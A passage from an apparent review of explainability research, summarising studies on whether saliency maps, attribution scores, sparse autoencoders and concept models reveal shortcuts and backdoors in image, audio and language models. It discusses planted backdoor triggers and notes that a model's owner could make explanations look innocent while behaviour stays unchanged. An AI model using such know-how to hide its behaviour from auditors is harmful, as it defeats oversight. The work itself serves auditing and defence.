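Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM therefore failed the test. Guided Backprop's heatmaps look sharp and convincing, but they resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values, which keeps the picture visible in the heatmap.

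In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of those labels. These networks could not have learned what a handwritten zero looks like. Guided Backprop still marked most of the zero as evidence for the network's answer.

Adebayo's team concluded that methods which fail these tests are unsuitable for finding faults in a model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a faithful heatmap would highlight it for both networks. They therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network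 to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, so its heatmaps depend on the weights, at least in such tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a different objection, that pure noise does very well on the randomization test because one random pattern never resembles the next. A faithful heatmap should partly survive randomization. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, the patch stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. They also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the output fell. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag, did better than gradients or integrated gradients on this measure.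 Some of these researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless.

An engineer can still use the test in a limited way. If the heatmap of an X-ray looks the same after she replaces the model's weights with random ones, for whatever reason, it cannot help her distinguish her model from an untrained one on that image. If the heatmap changes, she learns only that it depends on the weights in some way, which does not show that it is true of the model.

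### The impossibility theorem

Completeness does not guarantee a good explanation, even though a complete method attributes all of the change in the output to features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such methods may be no better than guessing at revealing how a model behaves near a given input.

The hospital tag with a brightness of 2 illustrates the problem. When there is only one feature, completeness alone fixes its score at f(2) − f(0) for a baseline of 0. Here are three possible models:

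| Model | Behavior near 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | flat | 1 |
| f(x) = x ÷ 2 | rising | 1 |
| f(x) = 1 | flat | 0 |

The score can be 1 whether or not the model responds to small changes in the tag. The two flat models behave identically near 2 but have different scores, because the score depends on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the image in question.

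In the general theorem, a user sees only a feature's attribution score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model. They might be "the output stays the same when this feature varies a little" and "the output changes". Whatever rule the user follows,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the probability of recognizing a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the probability of recognizing one that does not. Someone who flips a coin scores 0.5 on each, so the user can do no better than that. The theorem requires the following conditions:

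- The method is complete and also linear. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The range of possible models is wide enough. It must include models that behave as described near the input and follow simple bent lines elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
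- Sensitivity and specificity refer to the worst case among all these models.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The proof works like the table above. Changing a model's behavior far from the input can produce any attribution score without changing its behavior near the input.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on the kinds of networks people actually train, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets with ten networks for each. They tested how well each method could show whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which look only at the neighborhood of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well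 on the images. The image test was severe because it treated single pixels as features. A hospital tag covers many pixels and may be easier to detect.

The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, all of these methods describe its behavior correctly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. The user can also change the feature and run the model again. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a response. An attribution score can still suggest which feature to test, as the heatmap of the horse pictures did.

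A score near zero does not prove that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which the rules for admitting patients had Shapley values close to zero, and the researchers inferred that the rules did not affect the measured benefit of treatment. That inference may be correct, but the scores alone cannot establish it.

Methods can also make the opposite mistake of crediting something irrelevant. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained networks on simple images, then added a bright pixel to the corner of test images from one class. The networks had no reason to learn from that pixel during training, yet several methods, including LIME and SHAP, shifted some credit to it. Part of that credit could be deserved, because a network may react to a bright pixel it has never seen before. The team's proposed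 remedy, which checks how scores behave when features change slightly, reduced their measure of the problem by only 1.8% on average.

### Features and word vectors in language models

Researchers have also used random networks to test explanations of language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They also trained them on copies of the models that had random weights and could not produce sensible text.

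The researchers scored the resulting features with a common automatic procedure. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then reads texts with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marks are in the right places. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, although the gap was wider in small models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

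The descriptions of the random networks may well be accurate. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. However, Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. A good score is evidence that a description fits the texts on which a feature is active, but not that the model learned the concept during training or uses it to produce its answers.

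In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder rebuilds a set of activations by adding up directions, one for each active feature. In one version, the researchers kept every direction near its random starting point. In others, they completely froze either the directions or the part that decides when a feature is active. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had discovered real features, the fully trained ones should have scored much higher than these versions.

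| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random versions could still learn in their remaining parts, which partly explains why they did so well. But because the gaps were narrow, good results on these tests do not validate an autoencoder's features. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An engineer who suspects a rare fault would be most interested in the features these autoencoders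 missed.

A feature can also be real but have the wrong name. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for each of them might stand for "doctor" or "man". If it stands for "doctor" and makes the model choose masculine words, the model is inferring gender from a profession, but if it stands for "man", the model is translating correctly. Only texts about women doctors or men in other jobs can settle which name is right. The same ambiguity can affect any method that describes activations in words, including natural language autoencoders.

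In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tested two older ways of explaining language models. One relies on attention weights, which determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. A strong link from "Labradoodle" to "dog" might suggest that the model treats a Labradoodle as a kind of dog. When they shuffled the word vectors, added noise and swapped positions, the maps of these links still looked linguistically meaningful, though they judged this by eye, without a score. They also found that the activations at a word's position resembled the word's original vector substantially less by the middle layers, so a link between two positions there may not be a link between two words.

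The other approach trains a simple model to predict a word's properties, such as "has fur", from its vector in the language model. Researchers often take good predictions as proof that the vector contains those properties. On one collection of 541 concepts, the predictions scored 0.25, close to 0.27, the most the method could reach on such data. When Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might count as furniture, the score fell only to 0.23. A small drop is not surprising, because the other properties remained correct. When they shuffled all the properties, the score fell to 0.10. They emphasize that this is near 0.13, the most the method could reach on shuffled data, but it is still less than half the original score. A high score is weaker evidence that the vector contains the properties than it appears, though these results do not make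 it worthless.

### Models that people can read

The owner of a model can also alter the model so that its explanations look innocent while its behavior stays the same. This possibility follows from cases Jacovi and Goldberg cite, in which models make the same decisions but have different explanations.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain opaque models for important decisions and use readable ones instead. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the reasoning that nobody can guarantee a faithful explanation of a model not designed to be explained, so relying on such a model is too risky. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. The pneumonia model in which a doctor could redraw the graph for asthma supports her view, at least for data with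 46 meaningful features per patient. But a doctor would learn nothing from a separate graph for each of the many pixels in an X-ray.

Madsen and colleagues add that many companies lack the expertise to develop a readable model for their own purpose, and that the simple ones they could use, such as decision trees, cannot compete with ready-made neural networks. They also say that models developers present as readable are often readable only in part. Some answer a question by writing a short program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". Anyone can read the program, but a neural network carries out each step and may not do what the step's name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise insist on testing the claim that a model is readable, like any other claim.

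Concept bottleneck models apply Rudin's idea to images. Experts first choose a set of concepts and label training images with them. One part of the model then learns to estimate the concepts from an image, and another part computes the final answer from those estimates alone. In an invented example for knee X-rays, the second part might be this formula:

severity of arthritis = 2 × joint narrowing + 1 × bone spurs

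Suppose the model estimates 0.9 for narrowing and 0.2 for bone spurs, which makes a severity of 2.0. A radiologist who sees a normal joint space on the X-ray can correct the model by setting narrowing to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.2. She doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights. Lee and colleagues report that in 2020 Pang Wei Koh and others significantly improved predictions of knee arthritis when experts edited the concept estimates this way. Lee and colleagues add that the concepts are hard to reuse, since a new task, or sometimes just a new dataset, requires new ones.

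The part that estimates the concepts is still an ordinary neural network. It might estimate narrowing from the hospital tag if the tag usually accompanies narrowed joints. The radiologist would notice only if she compared the estimate with the X-ray.

Information can also leak past the named concepts, because each estimate is an exact number that can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose the model gives narrowed joints an estimate of 0.90 when there is no tag and 0.91 when there is one. If the second part is more flexible than a weighted sum, it can learn to treat the two values very differently. When developers train both parts together to get the final answer right, training favors encoding the tag this way whenever it helps predict the answer. The engineer would then see a diagnosis that seems to rest on a narrowed joint, although it depended on the tag.

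Leakage also makes corrections less dependable. If the radiologist replaces 0.91 with 1, she erases the code that the second part used, and the answer may get worse even though her correction is right. Developers can train the second part separately, on the experts' labels, so that it never learns the code. They can also round every estimate to yes or no, although the pattern of answers across many concepts can still carry some extra information.

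### Training a model so that its explanations can be measured

Madsen and colleagues think that neither side of this dispute has delivered consistently faithful explanations. One of their proposals is to train the model, without changing its structure, so that people can measure whether an explanation is faithful.

A common way to check a feature attribution is to erase the words or pixels that it ranks highest. If they matter, the output should change a lot. But a sentence with gaps in it, or a photograph with gray squares, is unlike anything in most training data, so the output may change even if the erased part was unimportant. To address this, some researchers retrain the model on inputs with the same parts missing, but this takes a lot of computation and no longer tests the original model.

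The proposal removes this difficulty by training the model to handle missing words. Andreas Madsen and others did this with RoBERTa, an older language model, without reducing its accuracy. They could then erase words and test the finished model directly. Suppose such a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an explanation ranks "wonderful" as the most important word. If hiding "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.40 and hiding a random word lowers it only to 0.93, the explanation has identified a word that matters to the model. Because the check takes little compute, software can try many rankings and keep the one that scores best.

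This demonstration covers only models that learn by filling in gaps. Madsen and colleagues expected that it might be hard to extend to models that learn by predicting the next word, as most chatbots do. Erasure also tests only one type of claim, that the output depends on certain parts of the input, so it cannot establish whether "doctor" is the right name for a feature.

Within those limits, measuring faithfulness would be more useful than labelling a method faithful or unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input for which it is wrong. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or type of input. A developer might report that heatmaps for a chest X-ray model pass the erasure test on 95% of images of adults and 60% of images of children. A hospital could use such figures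 to decide where to rely on the heatmaps, if its patients resemble those in the test.

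## Whether an unknown fault shows in the explanation

Even faithful heatmaps may reveal nothing if none of the inspected images contains the shortcut. Suppose 2% of the X-rays carry a hospital tag and the engineer inspects heatmaps for 50 images chosen at random. The probability that she sees no tagged image at all is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

She would have to inspect 149 heatmaps to bring this below 5%. With a backdoor, no number of heatmaps from ordinary images would be enough, because those images do not contain the trigger.

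Someone who already suspects the tag avoids this problem by picking tagged images. An explanation method can therefore work well for a fault the inspector already suspects and fail for an unknown one. To separate the two cases, researchers plant faults in models and examine what someone unaware of the faults would see in the explanations.

### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues, who described the engineer and her knee X-rays, did this for three tasks: grading arthritis in knee X-rays, naming a dog's breed, and estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. In each task, they altered the training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty" among the five stages of development. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

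Training on such images does not guarantee that a model learns the shortcut, so they checked. They took images without the shortcut that the model assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and counted how many switched:

spurious score = images that switch to the shortcut's class ÷ all images tested

If the model's prediction changes to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 hands when the tag appears, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class. The results therefore concern models that depend on a shortcut either heavily or hardly at all.

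They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model in three ways.

| Measure | Images | Heatmaps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | with the shortcut | faulty model's and an ideal one that marks only the shortcut | high |
| Unknown fault | without the shortcut | faulty model's and normal model's | low |
| False alarm | with the shortcut | normal model's and faulty model's | low |

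The unknown-fault measure represents the situation of an engineer who has no tagged images to look at. If the faulty model's heatmaps look just like a normal model's, she can't detect the fault from them. All three measures use a standard score for how similar two images look, with 1 meaning identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

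### Heatmaps of hand X-rays

They tested the gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known fault | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown fault | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
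| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known fault | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown fault | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it. They did not reveal the model's reliance on the blur, even on blurred images, so an engineer who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it with heatmaps. A blur covers the same pixels as the background, and as Delzer and Bender note, a heatmap cannot easily separate overlapping features.

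The unknown-fault scores are harder to interpret. Guided Backprop scored 0.75, meaning the faulty model's heatmaps looked much like a normal model's. But the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which the researchers' own scale counts as weak similarity, so their heatmaps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown fault. Supporting that conclusion requires knowing how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are. If they also score about 0.37, the difference comes from ordinary variation in training. In practice, the engineer has only one model, so she would have to notice that its heatmaps were odd without a normal model's for comparison.

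The false-alarm results are clearer because the normal model's heatmaps were also compared with the ideal one, which marks only the tag. On the hand images, the four methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal model, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty one. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.48 for the normal model and 0.49 for the faulty one. On dog photographs, the normal model's gradient heatmaps matched the ideal better than the faulty model's did, scoring 0.76 against 0.71. An engineer who saw a tag highlighted in a heatmap would therefore have little reason to believe that the model relied on it.

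### Concept scores and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues used the concept method of Kim and colleagues to explain the hand models. They had a radiologist mark the regions that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and used 325 images for each concept. When they also supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the faulty models relied on it. The method did not detect the blur even when they tested for it.

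When the concept method used only the medical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of faulty and normal models. This result would give an engineer nothing to act on, though it does not prove that the scores were the same. The concept method did produce fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, because it did not wrongly indicate that normal models relied on the shortcuts.

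Software can also propose the concepts, so nobody has to think of the tag beforehand. One method cuts images into segments and tests each as a possible concept. In the researchers' trial, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The last method ranked training examples by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, a faulty model's most influential examples were more often tagged too. To learn anything from this, the engineer would have to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the examples had in common.

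A common quality check for such rankings could even mislead her. It measures the share of top examples that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose when the model was faulty, probably because the shortcut makes the model process images of its class more similarly. Some of the results may also reflect the method, because the researchers computed influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network, whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

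### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. They told one of two groups that the model might rely on shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

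| | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among participants who had not been warned, the faulty model's rating was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. Whether that is a partial success depends partly on how an organization uses the ratings. A 3 could keep the model out of a hospital that requires a positive recommendation, but not out of one that goes ahead unless somebody objects.

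An explanation should also lower the rating of a faulty model more than that of a normal one. Training examples did not do this. Participants who saw them were more cautious, but gave both models a 3. Participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, so they probably noticed something, though not enough to make them reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their statistical tests that no method enabled people to detect an unknown shortcut.

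The only median rating below the middle of the scale was a 2, given to the faulty model by people who had been warned about the shortcuts and saw concept scores. They were also stricter with the normal model, which they rated 3, so the gap between the models was still one point. The warning may have made them more suspicious of every model rather than better at finding the faulty one. It did not help people who saw only predictions, who rated the faulty model above the normal one.

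Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a one-point gap may reflect a large or a small difference. Thirty of the participants were machine learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field, so an experienced engineer might do better. Other user studies have run similar tests on people with different backgrounds.

### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

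Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a wider range of faults and took human judgment out of the experiment. They trained 12 normal networks to recognize objects in photographs. These differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They then gathered 24 networks that someone had altered in one of seven ways, and measured how far each network's explanations departed from the normal ones:

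anomaly score = average distance from the altered network's picture to the normal networks' pictures ÷ average distance between the normal networks' pictures

The pictures here are the explanations of one photograph, and the distance is a computed measure that agrees well with how different two images look to people.

Suppose the heatmaps of three normal networks are at distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 from each other, which average 0.25. If a suspect network's heatmap is at distances of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 from those three, the average is 0.50 and the anomaly score is 2. A second suspect's distances are 0.22, 0.26 and 0.27, which average 0.25, so its score is 1, meaning that on average its heatmap differs from the normal ones no more than they differ from each other.

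Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary photographs. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of all 12 normal networks. They tested four attribution methods as well as caricatures, a form of feature visualization that creates an image exaggerating what one layer of the network responds to in a photograph. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

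| Alteration | Networks | Guided Backprop | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | Guided GradCAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images redrawn in other styles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on images altered to fool the network | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed in the corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
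| Blurred faces in the training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from the training images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alterations in the first three rows were easy to detect, but most of those networks were noticeably less accurate on ordinary test images. A developer would have seen the problem in the test score without computing an explanation.

Most of the other alterations barely changed the test score, just as a dangerous fault would. The networks with backdoors lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. Caricatures detected all six of them, even though none of the photographs contained a trigger, but detected only one of the four networks trained on images with class numbers in the corner. Integrated gradients detected all four of those networks but only one with a backdoor. An engineer who does not know what kind of fault to expect cannot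 know which method to use, and running them all increases the chance of a false alarm.

No method detected the network trained on blurred faces or any of the three trained without a particular class, such as backpacks. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated the analysis with two other distance measures, they got a few isolated detections of these networks. With so many combinations of method and measure, some of those could be luck.

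The test was designed to be easy, so passing it means little. In real use, normal networks differ in design and training as well as in their random starting points, which makes a faulty one harder to pick out. Half of the backdoors were made by altering 30% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would alter. A buyer will also rarely have 12 normal versions of the same model for comparison. However, the test may miss faults that a person would spot in the explanations, because it measures the distance between whole pictures, and a small patch of heat in a corner may barely change that distance.

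### Recognizing a trigger and learning that one exists

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was highest on the images that a network handled abnormally. For each fault, they mixed 40 normal images with 40 that caused the abnormal behavior, such as photographs containing the backdoor's trigger. They reported the AUC, which here is the probability that a random abnormal image has a higher anomaly score than a random normal one.

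All four attribution methods scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the backdoors. They did much worse on the missing classes (0.40 to 0.81) and on the numbers in the corner (0.42 to 0.85). Across all methods and faults, 54% of the scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that can't be distinguished from guessing with so few images.

The near-perfect scores for backdoors do not show that heatmaps solve the problem, because the experimenters had put the trigger into half the images themselves. The stop-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues, for example, mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed-limit sign. A heatmap of such a sign may well highlight the sticker, but to make one the buyer needs a photograph of a stop sign with that sticker, and only the attacker knows which sticker it is. If the buyer had the photograph, the classifier's wrong answer would expose the backdoor without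 a heatmap. Denain and Steinhardt likewise say that an inspector in the real world has to anticipate the inputs on which a model fails, while their test only requires recognizing them.

Recognition is still useful after an incident. Investigators with a photograph of the sign that the car ignored could use a heatmap to learn that the sticker was responsible rather than, say, the light. But the heatmap might not reveal the cause. Denain and Steinhardt cite a 2020 experiment in which most attribution methods could not locate more sophisticated triggers, and a 2023 experiment in which most methods roughly located the trigger but did no better than a simple baseline.

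### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to how Adebayo's team measured success. They tested the three measures on imitation explanations, including heatmaps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-fault measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect heatmap, so a high score did not show that an explanation contained anything useful. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had estimated the similarity of two random images at almost zero. The discrepancy suggests the measure depends heavily on how researchers prepare the images. The objection also applies to comparisons between types of explanation, because the measures use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples.

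Cardozo and colleagues proposed a test that uses a classifier instead of an engineer to detect faults from explanations. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to identify which came from faulty models. They then measured its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

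The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Depending on the shortcut, the classifier judged 72% to 83% of heatmaps correctly on one collection of shapes and 99% to 100% on another. It judged 68% to 89% of the explanations based on training examples correctly, and 57% to 74% of those based on concepts. It was often right even for images that had no shortcut and belonged to an unaffected class. On the second collection, it judged at least 98% of the heatmaps for such images correctly, though a person would see nothing unusual in them.

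Heatmaps can therefore contain evidence of a fault that human readers miss. This weakens the claim that explanations are uninformative about unknown faults, but it does little to help an engineer with one suspect model. Researchers trained the classifier on 70 models with a planted shortcut and 70 normal ones, then tested it on new models with the same shortcut. To train a classifier that detects reliance on hospital tags, an engineer would first have to think of hospital tags as a possible shortcut. A classifier trained on many kinds of shortcut might also recognize a new one, but this experiment did not test that. The shapes were also much simpler than X-rays.

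### Explanations that are built in

If post hoc explanations miss faults, models designed to be readable might do better. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared five post hoc methods with one such model, Attri-Net, on the task of detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Attri-Net still uses a neural network to map the evidence for each disease, but it then reaches its answer through a simple weighted sum of the map.

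Sun and colleagues added a shortcut to training images that showed the disease: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction at the bottom edge. They added it to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of these images and to none of the healthy ones. Their test images contained the shortcut in the same proportion. The test AUC rose with the proportion and was close to a perfect 1 at 100%.

The researchers then measured how much of the shortcut appeared among the 10% of pixels that an explanation ranked highest, and checked whether the explanation changed when they removed the shortcut. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but struggled with the bright lines, which only Attri-Net marked in a way people could interpret. Guided Backprop marked the shortcut about equally whether or not the model had learned it. Attri-Net and SHAP performed best overall, and the researchers conclude that both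 can reliably identify faulty behavior.

SHAP succeeded here, although it performed close to chance in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues. Those experiments scored single pixels, while here SHAP hid whole patches of the image. Hiding one patch can remove an entire tag, so SHAP comes close to testing what the model would do without the tag. Thin lines that run through many patches are harder to hide.

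But these are tests of a known fault. The measurement requires knowing where the shortcut is, and Sun and colleagues used only images in which adding or removing it changed the diagnosis. An engineer without that knowledge would see a mixture of images, many with no shortcut. Sun and colleagues regard testing with human readers as the ultimate test, but their experiment included none. The experiment gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models, but it tested only one such model.

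### Watermarks that the model ignores

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem of false alarms in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the answer. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. In the last, no images had a watermark.

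The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The other networks scored between 0.85 and 0.90 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five attribution methods and compared the average score of the pixels under the watermark with the average for the whole image. Under all three conditions, the ratio was around 2 when the image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not. The highest ratios came from networks trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark had been useful in training explained 2% to 3% of the variation in this ratio, while its presence in the test image explained about two thirds. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced similar pictures.

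In another experiment, the researchers reversed the code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The images looked the same and the networks were just as accurate. Yet with two of the methods, the watermark now scored lower than the rest of the image, because these methods were responding largely to the size of the pixel numbers.

Some of the relevance that heatmaps assigned to uninformative watermarks may be accurate, as with the bright pixel in Tan and colleagues' experiment. A network trained with watermarks on half the images in each class may have to process the watermark to recognize the animal underneath, so an accurate heatmap could highlight it. An engineer still could not tell from that heatmap whether the network uses the watermark to identify dogs.

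Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse pictures. That fault was certainly real, because Lapuschkin and colleagues turned a car into a horse by pasting in the tag. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for the older classifier but not for the neural network, which is some evidence that they responded to the model. But those two models were very different, and the cats and dogs example shows that heatmaps may not make this distinction between similar networks. A bright tag in a heatmap is a reason to test the tag, though many such tests will probably find nothing.

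### Searching for faults that nobody has suggested

The most encouraging result for unknown faults comes from work on sound recordings. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They then used a procedure that looked for patterns without any information about the second sound.

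The procedure divides a clip into pieces of a tenth of a second, masks different pieces and records how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the 10% that matter most and silences the rest. Six AI models that process audio then describe what remains. For each of the six, a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five recurring concepts that distinguish the class from the others. The procedure keeps a concept if it appears in at least three of the six lists.

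Bolaños and colleagues tested which classifiers had actually learned a shortcut by comparing each classifier's accuracy on clips with and without the accompanying sound. They averaged accuracy over target clips and all other clips.

| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with the sound | Accuracy without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
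| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the procedure clearly identified it in three of them. For the bird classifier, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person could investigate by listening to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

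Here, explanations revealed shortcuts that nobody had named in advance. This weakens the negative conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, who thought their results might not carry over from images to other kinds of data. The task was easier than it would be in practice, though, because the accompanying sound was in every target clip used for training and the procedure did not have to find rare examples.

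The kind of false alarm that Clark and colleagues found also had little chance to occur. Classifiers trained on clean clips never produced "laughter" as a concept for applause, but the applause clips in that comparison contained no laughter. Only the dog classifier shows what happens when a sound is present and the model does not use it. The lists also contained puzzling entries, such as "explosion" and "beep" for applause from one of the clean classifiers, which an engineer would have to check before dismissing.

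Researchers are trying to automate the search in image models too. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that maps how strongly a network's internal features influence one another and its answers. The method flags a feature as spurious if the network relies on it to recognize a class even though the two rarely occur together. In one widely used network, it flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which other researchers had already found. These two examples do not show how many faults the method misses. Lee and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple and data are scarce or corrupted, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

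The rule in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* also depends on the images used to count how often a feature and a class occur together. Freight cars without graffiti are easy to find, but if every X-ray of an arthritic knee in the engineer's collection has the hospital tag, the tag and the disease will look like a natural pair. The rule can't flag the tag until she gets X-rays from elsewhere.

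## Whether people shown explanations catch the model's errors

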